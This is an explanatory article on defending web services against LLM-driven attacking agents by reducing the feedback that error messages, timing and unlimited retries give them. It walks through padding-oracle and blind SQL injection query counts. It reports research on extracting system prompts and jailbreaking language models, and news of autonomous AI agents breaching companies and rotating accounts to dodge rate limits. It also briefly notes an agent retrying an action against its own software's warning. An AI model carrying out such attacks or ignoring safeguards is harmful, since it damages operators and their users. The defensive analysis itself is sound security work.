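# Reducing the feedback that error responses, timing and unlimited retries give to autonomous attackers

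## What an error response tells an attacker

Feedback reduction defends a computer system by limiting what an intruder can learn from failed attempts. A break-in usually involves many failures before a success, and most systems reply to a failed attempt. The reply may name what went wrong, and its timing may depend on the cause. The sender can often try again immediately. A defender can send the same error for every kind of failure, control how long replies take, and cap the number of attempts.

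Security engineers have given parts of this advice for about twenty years, but autonomous attackers are newer. An autonomous attacker, or attacking agent, is a program built on a language model that plans, tries and revises the steps of an attack with little or no human direction. It works by reading replies, but the argument that removing them would stop it depends on several claims, some much better supported than others.

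### Requests and replies

On the web, a program called the client sends a request to another program, the server. The request might be to fetch a page, log in with a name and password, or store a photo. The server works out what the request is for and sends back a response. Fielding, Nottingham and Reschke's *HTTP Semantics*, the 2022 standard for this exchange, lists web-crawling robots, household appliances and light bulbs as clients alongside web browsers. The exchange doesn't require a person at either end. The client uses the response to see whether its request succeeded and to choose its next step.

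The status code and the content of the response matter most for that choice. The status code is a three-digit number that sums up the outcome. Mozilla's *HTTP response status codes*, a reference page for web developers, lists codes from 200 to 299 as successes, 400 to 499 as client errors and 500 to 599 as server errors. After a failure, the content is usually an error message, a line or a page of text about what went wrong. The client can also measure how long the reply took, so "error response" here covers the text, the code and the delay.

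Fielding and colleagues recommend that a server explain nearly every error in the 400 range and indicate whether it is temporary or permanent. A defender who removes the explanation therefore departs from a recommendation, though not from a strict requirement. However, parlov's *4xx Client Error*, a documentation page that reprints this recommendation, describes the range as including "the primary oracle signal space". An oracle is a system whose replies, often by accident, answer a question about something secret.

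The standard also makes the protocol stateless, which means a server can interpret each request without reference to earlier ones. A client can keep every reply it receives, but to count one sender's failures, a server has to add its own way to recognise the sender and record the failures.

### The loop of an attacking agent

An attacking agent is a language model run by ordinary software. The software gives the model a goal and a written record of everything so far, and the model writes a plan and a next action. The software carries out the action, for instance by sending a request to the target, and adds the reply to the record. The model then reads the longer record and writes another action, and the cycle repeats until the agent reaches its goal or its budget of time and money runs out. One request and its reply count as one query.

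When a language model carries out an attack, each error response becomes part of the text it uses to choose its next step. Older scanning programs run a fixed list of checks and recognise only the replies their programmers anticipated, but a language model can make some use of almost any message, including plain prose written for human readers.

*A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reviews 81 papers on agents for penetration testing, which is authorised attack on a system to find its weaknesses. In early systems such as PentestGPT, the model proposed steps, and a human ran the commands and gave it the results. Later systems closed the loop by letting the model run commands and read their output directly. The survey also lists an early sign that this loop matters. In InterCode, a 2023 test environment, models that could act over several turns beat models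 that had only one.

The loop now works well enough to replace a good deal of human skill. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reused a set of hacking exercises from an earlier RAND study, in which people had up to eight hours and the best chatbots of August 2025 but almost never solved the harder exercises. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing and running programs, was given simple prompts that contained no real security knowledge. It solved every exercise in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. Nobody was defending the targets, and RAND's team asks for future tests with active defenders. Those tests would have to include feedback reduction, among other things.

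Criminals also use AI agents that troubleshoot their own failures. eSecurity Planet's *Google Warns Hackers Are Turning AI Agents Into Attack Tools* (September 2026) reports Google's account of agents that do this while scanning systems and harvesting credentials, still under human direction. Otto (2026) reports in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* that by mid-November Google had found what its analysts believe is the first attack that AI ran from start to finish without a human. The same month, Switzerland confirmed its first five attacks with AI agents. Four succeeded, two of them against critical infrastructure, according to The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026). Four out of five is probably not a useful estimate of the success rate, since official counts seldom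 include attacks that fail early.

Agents do not always use the replies they get. In *From Assistant to Agent* (2026), a study of how penetration-testing systems fail, one agent kept retrying a failed edit to a script after its own software had returned an explicit warning not to, and it tried the same edit again later in the run. Ignoring feedback makes an agent less effective, but it also means that withholding feedback hinders the agent less.

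### Facts, differences and diagnoses

Consider a login page. The server receives a name and a password and looks for the name first. If there is no such name it replies "no such account". If the name exists but the password does not match, it replies "wrong password". Both messages are considerate towards a forgetful customer. For an attacker, "wrong password" confirms that the name is real. MITRE's *CWE-204* uses almost exactly this example, and notes that it makes it easier to obtain half of the necessary credentials. (MITRE is an American non-profit organisation, and CWE, the Common Weakness Enumeration, is its public catalogue of the types of flaw that occur in software and hardware.)

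Suppose an attacker has 1,000 possible names and 1,000 possible passwords. Only one name is real, and only one password fits it. If every failure looks the same, finding the right pair may take up to a million tries. If a wrong name and a wrong password produce different messages, the attacker can find the name in at most 1,000 tries and then the password in at most another 1,000.

When a login page returns one message for an unknown username and another for a wrong password, the attacker learns which failure occurred, even though neither message contains a secret. A difference in status code, page length or response time can reveal the same thing. A page that uses a single message for both failures still leaks this information if it responds immediately to an unknown username but takes longer when it has a password to check. Each response reveals little, but an attacker can learn more by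 repeating requests. The best-known example is the padding oracle, which reveals whether a decrypted message had correctly formed padding (filler at its end) and can let an attacker recover a whole secret over many requests.

Other error replies reveal *facts*, such as the software's version, a file's location on disk or the name of a database table. An attacker needs only one such reply, and the fact stays useful afterwards. MITRE's *CWE-209* gives examples including a program that prints the location of its configuration file whenever it cannot reach its database, and a mail server that revealed a password in an error message. One fact can also help an attacker find another. A failed attempt to read a forbidden file may return the full path of the installed program, which gives the attacker a good idea of where the forbidden file is.

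A *diagnosis* explains why an attempt failed, and so how to repair it. For example, a date field gives a diagnosis when it rejects an entry with the words "use the form year-month-day". *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop* (2026) reports how diagnoses helped language models in a setting without attacks, where they had to correct faulty plans in TextWorld, a text-based game environment. Some models were told only that a certain command was not admissible. Others were also given the location of the fault, the command as the checker had received it, and the commands that would have been allowed. With equal computing budgets, the fuller feedback led to much better repair. The same mechanism applies to attacks, but the size of the effect may not carry over, because the checker was built to help and a hostile server is not.

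A single error response can do all of this. Suppose a web page shows visitors the raw error message from its database. The message gives an attacker a fact (the name of a table), a difference (it appears only for some inputs) and something close to a diagnosis (the malformed query).

### Where the leaks sit in MITRE's catalogue

Most of these leaks have long had entries in MITRE's CWE catalogue. CWE-209 covers error messages that reveal sensitive facts about the system, its users or its data. CWE-203 covers any observable difference in behaviour that exposes something relevant to security. Its more specific entries include CWE-204, for differences in the response itself, as on the login page, and CWE-208, for differences in timing. The recorded cases of CWE-208 include products that answered immediately when a user did not exist and a file server whose reply time revealed valid names. The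 three entries on differences date from 2006.

None of these entries is specifically about diagnoses, perhaps because a diagnosis often contains nothing sensitive. The rule about the date field, for example, could appear in a public manual. In its mitigation advice, MITRE does warn that attackers can use detailed messages to refine their original attack, and it recommends that messages not reveal how the system determined the error. But a developer who uses the catalogue to look for secrets in error messages could remove every secret and leave the diagnoses in place. That may be a serious omission when an attacker revises its attack after each reply.

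### The argument for reducing feedback

Defenders seldom spell out the case for feedback reduction as an argument. It seems to need five premises:

1. An attacking agent depends on the target's replies to choose its next step.
2. Error replies carry much of what the agent needs.
3. The defender can remove that information, both from the content of replies and from their timing.
4. With what is left, the agent needs more tries than rate limits, cost or the risk of detection allow.
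5. Legitimate users can bear the loss.

If all five hold for a system, reducing feedback should lower the attack success rate (the share of attack runs that reach their goal within a fixed budget), and the benefit should outweigh the drawbacks. If any of the first four fails, the benefit shrinks or disappears. If only the last fails, the defence works, but its drawbacks outweigh the benefit. Each can also hold only partly, or for some targets and not others. All five have weaknesses that are already apparent, and all five are tested in later sections.

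Agents can learn how to attack a target from more than its replies. Otto describes a system, found by Google in November, that compares the code of widely used software before and after a security fix, infers the flaw from the change and drafts an attack. Such an agent does most of its work before it contacts the target, and then needs little from it beyond a sign of success. If the software is public, an attacker can also install a copy and read its errors there in full.

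The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Hacker Targets Perplexity, Reportedly Breaches Two Other Companies* (2026) describes an autonomous agent that spent about two weeks in late October and early November 2026 trying to get into Perplexity, an AI company. The agent changed its approach when a block stopped it, so it was reading refusals. It also searched public code repositories and published software packages for credentials, which no change to Perplexity's error messages would have affected.

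Whether a defender can remove the information depends partly on what produces the error messages. MITRE distinguishes errors that a program's own code constructs from errors that come from its surroundings, such as the language interpreter, whose wording the programmer does not directly control. It adds that there may be too many possible error conditions to check in the time available. A login page must also respond differently when it lets the right person in than when it refuses someone, so that difference will remain after any clean-up.

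In the Perplexity case, the agent sent about 48,000 requests in 13 minutes, roughly 60 a second. Whenever it hit a limit on one account, it switched to a new one, and it went through more than 40 accounts and about 290 intermediary addresses. Per-account limits therefore did not cap its total number of tries. According to the chief executive, the agent failed to reach internal systems because Perplexity's software ran a check at the moment of each outgoing connection. That check would have worked however informative the refusals were. The burst was also conspicuous, and Perplexity's own agent platform flagged it. More tries raise an attacker's risk of detection if somebody is watching.

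Defenders can easily misjudge how much vague error messages burden legitimate users. MITRE warns that a message can be too cryptic and confuse the people it is for. Legitimate clients are also increasingly AI agents, which learn from errors in the same way that attacking agents do. *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most* (2026) examines 3,001 error messages from 150 widely used servers that connect AI agents to outside tools, and assesses whether the reader of each message could act on it. It also reviews earlier work in which removing detail from one kind of error message lowered the rate at which coding agents repaired their mistakes. Defenders want that effect on attackers, but a server that cannot distinguish attacking agents from legitimate ones will impose it on both.

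## How many replies an attacker needs

*Security Flaws Induced by CBC Padding*, published by the cryptographer Serge Vaudenay in 2002, describes how a server can reveal the contents of an encrypted message, without revealing the key, just by reporting whether the message ends in valid padding, or filler. The paper is the source of the best-known padding oracle, and simple arithmetic gives the number of replies the attack needs.

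### The padding oracle

A block cipher encrypts data in pieces of a fixed size. AES, the most widely used one today, works on blocks of 16 bytes. A byte is eight bits, so it has 256 possible values. Few messages fill their last block exactly, so the sender fills the remaining space with extra bytes called padding. Under the rule that Vaudenay examined, each padding byte holds the number of padding bytes. A message that is one byte short ends in a 1, one that is two bytes short ends in two 2s, and so on. The receiver decrypts the message, checks that the ending follows the rule and removes the padding.

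In cipher block chaining (CBC), the sender mixes each block with the previous encrypted block before encrypting it, so that identical pieces of text look different in transit. After decrypting a block, the receiver uses the previous encrypted block to undo the mixing. An attacker who intercepts that previous block can't decrypt it but can change it, and changing one of its bytes alters the matching byte of the next block's decrypted text in a predictable way. The attacker knows only the difference between that byte's old and new values, not the values themselves.

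The server accepts the format if the altered text happens to end in valid filler, and otherwise returns an error. Acceptance nearly always means that the last byte is now 1, because longer filler needs several bytes to match at once. Since the attacker knows both this value and the change that produced it, they can work out the original byte. One of the 256 possible changes to the last byte produces a 1, and the attacker finds it after about 128 tries on average.

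The attacker can recover the other bytes because valid filler comes in several lengths. An attacker who knows the last byte can hold its altered value at 2, so the reply depends only on whether the altered second-last byte is also 2. Finding that byte takes about 128 more tries. The attacker can then work back to the start of the block, guessing one byte at a time.

For a 16-byte block this comes to 16 × 128, or about 2,048 queries. (Vaudenay's example uses 8-byte blocks and needs 1,024.) Guessing the whole block at once would take about 2^127 attempts, a 39-digit number. The attacker saves by checking each part separately, as on the login page, where separate error messages cut 1,000 × 1,000 guesses to 1,000 + 1,000. The number of queries grows in proportion to the message's length. The agent that attacked Perplexity this autumn sent 2,048 requests about every 33 seconds during its burst.

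The leak does not require an error message. Under the IPsec standard for encrypting internet traffic, a receiver that found bad padding discarded the message and logged the error. Vaudenay thought it reasonable to assume that an attacker could still tell from the receiver's lack of activity whether the padding was valid.

### Bits per query

A bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes/no question when both answers are equally likely. If every value of a 16-byte block is equally likely, the block holds 128 bits. The padding oracle reveals all 128 in about 2,048 replies, so each reply gives 1/16 of a bit on average.

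A yes/no reply can carry up to one bit, sixteen times the padding oracle's average. The oracle's replies carry less because the answer is nearly always no. On the first try at a new byte, the chance of a yes is 1 in 256, and the reply carries only about 0.037 bits. Each no eliminates one candidate, so later replies carry a little more, up to a full bit when only two candidates remain. If each reply halved the remaining candidates, 8 replies would determine a byte and 128 would determine the block, but the padding check tests only one candidate at a time.

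The number of different replies a system can give is therefore a poor guide to how much it leaks. Daniel Bleichenbacher's 1998 attack on RSA encryption also relied on a server whose replies showed whether a message was correctly formatted, but it needed so many replies that it became known as the million message attack.

The same calculation applies to the login page. Finding one username and password pair among a million takes about 20 bits. If every failure returns the same message, the attacker needs about 500,000 tries on average, so each query leaks about 0.00004 bits. Separate messages for a wrong username and a wrong password bring the average down to about 1,000 tries, or 0.02 bits per query. A uniform error message therefore cuts the leak per query by a factor of 500, but each refusal still rules out one pair.

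### The minimum for any attacker

Those figures describe particular attacks, and a cleverer attacker might do better. Fano's inequality, an old result in information theory, sets a limit that applies to all of them. Scarlett and Cevher (2019), in *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation*, explain it and the steps that turn it into a minimum number of observations. For an attacker who wants to identify a secret, the result is:

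n ≥ ((1 − e) × log₂ K − 1) / I

Here n is the number of queries, and K is the number of possible secrets, which the formula assumes are equally likely. Identifying one of them takes log₂ K bits (128 for the 16-byte block). e is the chance of a wrong answer that the attacker will tolerate, so e = 0.01 for an attacker who wants to be right 99% of the time. I is the most information about the secret, in bits, that any one reply can carry.

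The attacker starts out missing log₂ K bits. Because its answer may be wrong with probability e, some uncertainty can remain at the end, and Fano's inequality limits how much. Resolving it takes at most one bit to tell the attacker whether the answer is right, plus, in the fraction e of cases where it is wrong, at most log₂ K bits to identify the real secret. The attacker must therefore have learned at least log₂ K − 1 − e log₂ K bits from the replies, which is the numerator of the formula. Since n replies of at most I bits each carry at most n × I bits, dividing the numerator by I gives the minimum number of replies.

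With a 16-byte block and an error of 1%, the minimum depends on I as follows.

| Most that one reply can carry | Minimum number of queries |
|---|---|
| 1 bit | 126 |
| 1/2 bit | 252 |
| 1/16 bit | 2,012 |
| 1/1,000 bit | 125,720 |
| 1/1,000,000 bit | about 126 million |

Halving I doubles the minimum, but the minimum becomes infinite only if I is zero, meaning that replies don't depend on the secret. A login page can't achieve that, because it has to let the right person in. Random errors in the replies also reduce I. Scarlett and Cevher's treatment of noisy tests implies that a yes/no reply carries half a bit if it is wrong at random 11% of the time, and about 0.03 bits if it is wrong 40% of the time. Even a 40% error rate raises the minimum only about 34-fold.

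Cryptographers have found the same pattern in timing attacks. The usual countermeasure, message blinding, randomises the data that a cryptographic computation works on. Backes and Köpf (2008) found in *Formally Bounding the Side-Channel Leakage in Unknown-Message Attacks* that blinding slows the leak, but the attacker still eventually gets the complete secret.

The minimum holds even if the attacker reads each reply before choosing the next query, as Scarlett and Cevher show, though they advise care in applying it. After a few replies the possible secrets are no longer equally likely to the attacker, so the value used for I must be the most that a reply could carry whatever the attacker already knows. For the padding oracle, using the 0.037 bits of the very first reply gives a "minimum" of about 3,400 queries, but the real attack needs far fewer because its later replies carry more. The formula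 also works with the average over a whole attack, and an average of 1/16 bit gives the 2,012 in the table, close to the actual 2,048.

Whether adaptive attacks need fewer queries in practice depends on the problem. Scarlett and Cevher discuss group testing, where a laboratory looks for a few defective items by testing pooled samples. In some versions of that problem, choosing each pool based on earlier results saves almost no queries when the number of items is large. In a padding oracle attack, adapting saves nearly all of them, because an attacker with a fixed list of queries would have to allow for every possible value of the bytes not yet found, which would multiply the number of guesses. Köpf and Basin model adaptive attacks directly and express the attacker's remaining uncertainty as a function of the number of interactions. For the padding oracle, that uncertainty falls by 8 bits about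 every 128 queries until it reaches zero.

The formula gives only the minimum number of queries, and real attacks may need far more. For the login page with a million pairs, the minimum is 19 queries, but the average is half a million when all failures look alike. The formula is also a poor guide to the success rate of an attacker with too few queries. For an attacker who gets only 100 yes/no replies about a 16-byte block, Fano's inequality allows a success rate of up to 79%. Direct counting gives a much stronger guarantee, which makes it more useful for a system with a tight cap on tries. A hundred yes/no replies can come out in at most 2^100 ways, so they can lead to at most 2^100 different final answers out of 2^128, and the chance of success is below one in 250 million.

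### Leakage from language models

Few researchers have measured bits per query in attacks that involve language models. Kaneko and Baldwin did so in *Bits Leaked per Query* (October 2025), for attacks on the language model itself. They studied three goals: getting a model to reveal its system prompt (the operator's hidden instructions), getting it to produce harmful content that it would normally refuse, and recovering text that they had made the model "unlearn". They tested seven models from 2024 and early 2025: GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-R1, three sizes of OLMo 2 and two versions of Llama 4. For system prompts and unlearned text, an attack succeeded if the recovered text was at least 80% similar to the original on a standard measure of overlap. For harmful content, they used an automatic moderation tool to judge success. Each attack could use at most 2,000 queries.

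The experiment varied how much the target disclosed. The attacker always saw the text of the answer. In some conditions it also saw token probabilities (how likely the model considered each fragment of text), the reasoning the model writes before answering, or both. Attacks took roughly a thousand queries with the answer text alone, about a hundred with token probabilities, and a few dozen with visible reasoning.

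Kaneko and Baldwin then estimated the bits leaked per query in each setting and plotted them against the number of queries, with both axes logarithmic. A slope of −1 means that halving the bits leaked per query doubles the number of queries needed. Adaptive attacks gave average slopes between −0.97 and −1.03 for all seven models. Kaneko and Baldwin write that none of these differs significantly from −1, although their table gives one p-value of 0.039, for DeepSeek-R1, which is unremarkable with this many tests. Non-adaptive attacks gave slopes between −0.32 and +0.26, so extra disclosure hardly helped them. Those attacks didn't use the token probabilities at all, and their results were the same whether or not the probabilities were disclosed.

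The models' answers also leaked fewer bits when they were less random, and attacks then needed more queries, following the same relationship. A defender can therefore reduce the leak by making replies vary less, without removing any field from them, and a uniform error message is the extreme case of this.

The paper's theory is less reliable than its measurements. Besides the general formula given above for a secret with K possible values, the paper offers a shorter one, n ≥ log₂(1/e) / I, as a minimum for every kind of target, which cannot be right in general. If the secret is a single yes/no fact and the server answers truthfully when asked, I is one bit and one reply settles the question with no chance of error. Yet the shorter formula gives a minimum of seven replies for an error of 1%, and infinitely many for certainty. The proof fails because it sets log₂(1/e) as an upper limit on the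 uncertainty that may remain at the end, then treats the same quantity as information the attacker must collect.

For a secret with many possible values, the shorter formula gives a valid but weak minimum. For the 16-byte block, it requires 7 yes/no replies, while the full formula requires 126. It works better as an estimate of how many *noisy* yes/no replies are enough, because an attacker can quickly reduce the error by repeating a question. *Spore* (2026), a paper on extracting private data from language models, nevertheless repeats the formula as a general minimum for "reliable recovery".

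The experiments also counted something different from what the theory describes. The theory concerns an attacker who tries to identify a fixed property from a series of replies, whereas the attackers in the experiments kept trying until something worked. An attacker can find a request that works without identifying anything, and a failed request may reveal a lot.

The inverse law is therefore best read as an empirical fit. In these adaptive attacks on these models, the number of queries was roughly proportional to one over the estimated leak. The estimates are approximate, since they come from a separately trained neural network. MBZUAI's *How many queries does it take to break an AI?* (2025), a summary from the university where Kaneko and Baldwin work, acknowledges this and adds that real systems can leak through response times and caching, which the study left out. Nobody appears to have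 repeated the measurement on the error messages of ordinary web servers. Larger leaks probably mean fewer queries there too, but the figures of a thousand, a hundred and a few dozen probably don't apply, since a paragraph of model output can carry much more information than a status code.

MBZUAI also proposes using the result to limit how fast an attacker can progress. If a service discloses I bits per query and allows N queries an hour, the attacker can gain at most N × I bits an hour. The problem with the shorter formula doesn't affect this limit, which depends only on adding up the information in the replies. Cutting both the leak per query and the permitted number of queries by a factor of ten therefore makes the minimum time for an attack a hundred times as long.

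### Classifiers that hide their scores

Machine-learning researchers faced the same question years earlier. A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories, such as labelling a photograph "cat" or "dog". Many commercial classifiers return a confidence score along with the label. A small change to the photograph often changes the score but not the label, so an attacker who can see the score knows whether the change brought them closer to a different label. Removing the scores is an obvious defence, much like replacing a detailed error message with a plain refusal.

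In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) tested how many queries an attacker needs to copy a classifier, with and without its scores. In the simplest kind of model, each score gives the attacker one equation, and the attacker needs only as many equations as the model has unknown numbers. They trained models on the commercial services of Amazon and BigML, then used between 650 and 4,013 queries to make copies that agreed with the originals on every input tested. When they removed the scores and left only the labels, new attacks still produced copies that agreed on more than 99% of inputs, but needed up to 100 times as many queries.

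*Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) reports attacks that needed even more queries. The attacks used adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a classifier choose the wrong label. Each attack had to make an image classifier give a particular wrong label, chosen at random, and the paper gives the median number of queries at three levels of disclosure.

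| What the attacker sees | Median queries | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities for all categories | 11,550 | 99.2% |
| Top label and its score | 49,624 | 93.6% |
| Top label only | 2.7 million | 90% |

Hiding everything except the label raised the median number of queries more than 200-fold, but the success rate fell by only nine percentage points. Ilyas and colleagues had set query caps high enough for most attacks to finish. A real service with a cap of, say, 100,000 queries would have stopped most label-only attacks and allowed most of the others. At the $2.40 per thousand queries that one image service charged at the time, the median label-only attack would have cost about $6,500.

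For some goals, hiding scores achieves almost nothing. *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (2020) studied attackers who want to know whether a particular record, such as one patient's file, was in a classifier's training data. A defence that distorts the scores defeated the attacks that rely on them, but attacks that use only labels performed nearly as well as before, because this type of defence leaves the labels unchanged. Cleaning up the text of error messages could fail in the same way if the status codes stay the same.

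Better methods have probably brought the counts down since then. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026), a paper on defending classifiers, reports that the strongest attacks that use scores need only dozens of queries, compared with thousands for attacks that see only labels. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) reports that label-only attacks often need up to tens of thousands of closely similar queries, a pattern that defenders can look for if they keep a record of queries. These numbers aren't directly comparable with those from 2018, since forcing a particular wrong label is harder than causing any mistake. Still, the gap between having scores and not having them has stayed at around a hundredfold or more. A query limit set just below what the best published attack needs could fail as attacks improve.

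A defender can also make the secret harder to determine, which raises K in the formula. *Query complexity of adversarial attacks* (2020) gives a lower bound on the number of queries needed by an attacker who knows neither the classifier's training data nor the random choices made during its training. The more unpredictable the boundary between categories, the more queries the attacker needs. Similarly, a longer random password on a login page increases the number of attempts a guessing attack needs, whatever the error messages reveal.

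In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) used the token probabilities that commercial services returned to work out part of the models behind them. For less than $20, they recovered the whole final layer of two older OpenAI models, ada and babbage. In a test on an open model whose internal representation is 2,048 numbers wide, they couldn't determine that width from fewer than 2,048 full replies, but slightly more than 2,048 were enough. After they disclosed the attack, OpenAI and Google modified their services to prevent it or make it more expensive. Carlini and colleagues had already considered future interfaces that return no probabilities.

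### What the counts assume

All of these counts assume that the secret stays the same while the attacker collects replies. Backes and Köpf note that the number of measurements may have a natural limit, such as the number of times a system reuses a session key (a temporary key for one conversation). Vaudenay's paper describes such a limit in TLS 1.0, the protocol that then protected web traffic. After a padding error, the server ended the session and threw away its key. Vaudenay calls this kind of server a "bomb oracle" because it either confirms a guess or ends the session. The attacker then has one chance in 256 of learning the last byte of a block and one in 65,536 of learning the last two.

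WTLS, a variant of TLS for mobile phones, sent padding errors as warnings and usually kept the session open, because agreeing on a new key took a phone's processor a lot of work. That gave an attacker everything the 2,048-query attack needs. Some implementations limited the number of errors per session, though the standard didn't require it. Both protocols had the same weakness in their padding check, and how much an attacker could exploit it depended mostly on whether a failed check ended the session.

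Changing the key doesn't always change the secret, though. If an email program sends the same password at the start of every session, an attacker who can test one guess per session can still eliminate candidates. A password used on a login page may stay the same for years. Fixes for padding oracles had to deal with secrets that repeat across sessions as well as with error messages.

The counts also assume that the attacker knows which question to ask. The formula needs a list of K possible secrets and some way of asking about them. Vaudenay had both, since the padding rule was public and a byte can have only 256 values. The rule had been in a published standard since 1996, but the attack became public only in 2001. In *CBC Padding*, an earlier version of the paper, Vaudenay thanks students who found the attack during an examination. An attacking agent today doesn't have to discover it, because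 the padding oracle has been in textbooks and on public websites for two decades and is very likely to be in the text that language models learn from.

Against an unfamiliar web application, an agent has no such list. It doesn't know whether the application has a flaw, or what kind to look for, so there is no K to put into the formula. For the same reason, bits per query measures some kinds of feedback better than others. It captures the difference between "no such account" and "wrong password" well, but it counts a diagnosis, such as the date field's hint about its format, as zero bits, even though the hint might save an agent dozens of failed attempts.

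The possible secrets are rarely equally likely. Many people choose the same passwords, so an attacker who tries the most popular ones first will often need far fewer queries than the average for equally likely secrets.

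## Making every failure look the same

The obvious fix for a leaky login page or a padding oracle is a uniform error, meaning the same reply for every kind of failure. The designers of web encryption have prescribed uniform errors since 1999, but many systems that adopted them kept leaking information.

### What has to be identical

In September 2010, researchers demonstrated a padding oracle in ASP.NET, Microsoft's framework for building websites. Many site owners had written their own error pages and wanted to know whether those were safe. According to Microsoft's *Frequently Asked Questions about the ASP.NET Security Vulnerability*, such a page was adequate only if a client could never tell errors apart by the time they took or by any part of the response, including its status code.

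Apart from timing, a uniform error has the same text, status code, headers, length and redirect for every failure. (Headers are lines of technical information sent before the page, which browsers don't normally display.) All five matter because an attacker's software can compare replies byte by byte. If a server sets a cookie only when a username exists, the headers reveal that the username exists even if the visible page is the same. An extra full stop in one of two messages changes its length. A redirect can reveal information through the address it points to. One site owner who followed Microsoft's advice noticed that failed requests now led to an address with an extra parameter, and asked whether an attacker could use it. Microsoft's instructions later included a rule to block requests that contained the parameter.

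The reply to a failed request must be the same whichever check the request failed. Replies to different requests can still differ. For example, a login page can repeat the username that the visitor typed, because the visitor already knows it.

Some differences between errors are harmless by this standard. In the notes *Security of CBC Ciphersuites in SSL/TLS* (2004), Bodo Möller, a developer of the encryption library OpenSSL, accepts a separate error for an encrypted message whose length isn't a multiple of the block size, since anyone can see the length without asking the server. The same reasoning would allow a date field's error to explain the expected format, so a defender who also wants to keep attacking agents from learning why a request failed needs a stricter rule.

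Errors are also hard to make uniform because several programs on one site can produce them. Site owners who applied Microsoft's advice reported that requests for missing pages returned the new error page, but requests for missing folders still returned the web server's standard "not found" page. Microsoft had ruled out a separate "not found" page because the attack depended on telling that error from others.

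Staff still need to know what went wrong, so the details usually go into a log. Möller warned that even a log can reveal which error occurred. An attacker who can't open the file may still be able to see how much it grows, and different errors may add entries of different lengths.

### Login, password reset and sign-up

The University of Texas at Austin tells its web developers not to reveal whether the username or the password was wrong when a login fails, and most login pages now follow this rule. The rule is meant to prevent account enumeration, in which an attacker scans for valid usernames.

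The password-reset page raises the same problem. If it replies "we have sent you a link" to a real address and "no such account" to any other, an attacker can enumerate accounts there without using the login page. The usual fix is to give the same reply in both cases, such as "if this address has an account, we have sent a link to it". The mailbox's owner then learns from the email, rather than from the page, whether the account exists.

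The sign-up page is harder to fix. Two people can't have the same username, so the site has to refuse a taken name, and the refusal confirms that the account exists. In the earlier example, a uniform login error raised the average number of tries from about 1,000 to about 500,000. If the sign-up page reveals which names exist, the average falls back to about 1,000.

Sites that use email addresses as usernames can avoid revealing at sign-up whether an account exists. The sign-up page accepts any address and asks the visitor to check their email. The email contains a link to finish signing up or, if the address already has an account, a note saying so. Sites that let people choose public nicknames can't do this, and forums display the names anyway.

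A lockout message can also reveal whether an account exists. Suppose a site locks an account after ten wrong passwords but counts failures only for real accounts. An attacker can then enter ten wrong passwords for a name and see whether the message appears. To prevent this, the site has to count failures for invented names as well and display the same message for them.

These leaks come from pages that all check the same list of accounts, though different teams may have written them at different times. Uniform errors therefore protect the list only if every page that checks it uses them.

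### Database errors

Many web pages put what a visitor types into a database command. In an injection attack, the visitor types something that the database runs as part of the command. For example, a badly built search box might let a visitor add their own condition to the site's query.

As a first defence, many developers replace raw database errors with a generic page. This hides the error text, but the attacker can often still see whether the page changed. If the attacker adds a condition to the query, the search results may stay the same when it is true and disappear when it is false, which lets the attacker get answers to yes/no questions about the database.

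Vumetric, a security company, describes how an attacker can find a table's name this way. The attacker asks whether a letter of the name is in the second half of the alphabet, and each answer halves the possibilities. Five answers are enough to identify any of 26 letters, so a ten-letter name takes at most 50 queries, while guessing whole names could take 141 trillion. Each reply gives about 0.94 bits, roughly fifteen times the average for a padding oracle, because the attacker can choose questions that split the possibilities evenly.

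The developer might go further and return the same page whether the condition is true or false. The attacker can then try to make the database do more work in one case than the other, and infer the answer from the delay. Hiding errors and differences in content slows the attack but does not stop it, because the database still runs the attacker's instructions.

Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection by sending the database a fixed command with blanks in it and supplying the visitor's input separately, so the database treats the input only as data. Once every query is parameterised, an attacker can no longer inject commands, and detailed error messages no longer help with this attack. Uniform errors are still useful as a second layer of defence because large sites tend to have a few old queries that nobody has converted.

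### The ASP.NET padding oracle

ASP.NET sites stored some of their data in visitors' browsers, encrypted so that visitors could neither read nor alter it. This data included the ViewState, a hidden field in a web form that recorded the state of the page. The browser later sent the data back, and the server decrypted it. Microsoft's *Understanding the ASP.NET Vulnerability* (17 September 2010) explains that when an attacker sent back an altered version, the error code showed whether the server had decrypted it properly.

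The server returned a general error, status code 500, when the padding was incorrect. When the padding was correct but the contents were meaningless, the server looked for something that didn't exist and returned a 404, "not found". This difference was enough for the attack that Vaudenay had described eight years earlier. Microsoft expected an attack to show up as thousands, or more likely tens of thousands, of these errors.

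The attacker could also use the difference between two error codes to run the process in reverse and encrypt data of their choosing. On newer versions of ASP.NET, this let them request any file in the web application, including the configuration file, where some sites kept database passwords.

Microsoft had no patch ready, so it published a workaround under the heading "Silencing the Oracle". It told site owners to return the same error page for every error and, on newer versions, to delay that page by a random time of up to about a quarter of a second. Microsoft (2010) described such workarounds as changes that help block known attacks but don't correct the underlying flaw.

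Many site owners couldn't see what the delay added once the pages were identical. Troy Hunt, a software developer who writes about security, describes a test of this in *Why sleep is good for your app's padding oracle health*. Hunt used a new ASP.NET site on a local computer, with the single error page in place and every other program closed. Hunt sent 1,500 requests that caused a decryption error and 1,500 that caused a "not found" error, discarded the outliers and kept 1,000 times for each. The replies looked identical, but the decryption errors took 10% longer, averaging 3,090 ticks of the computer's clock compared with 2,802 for the "not found" errors.

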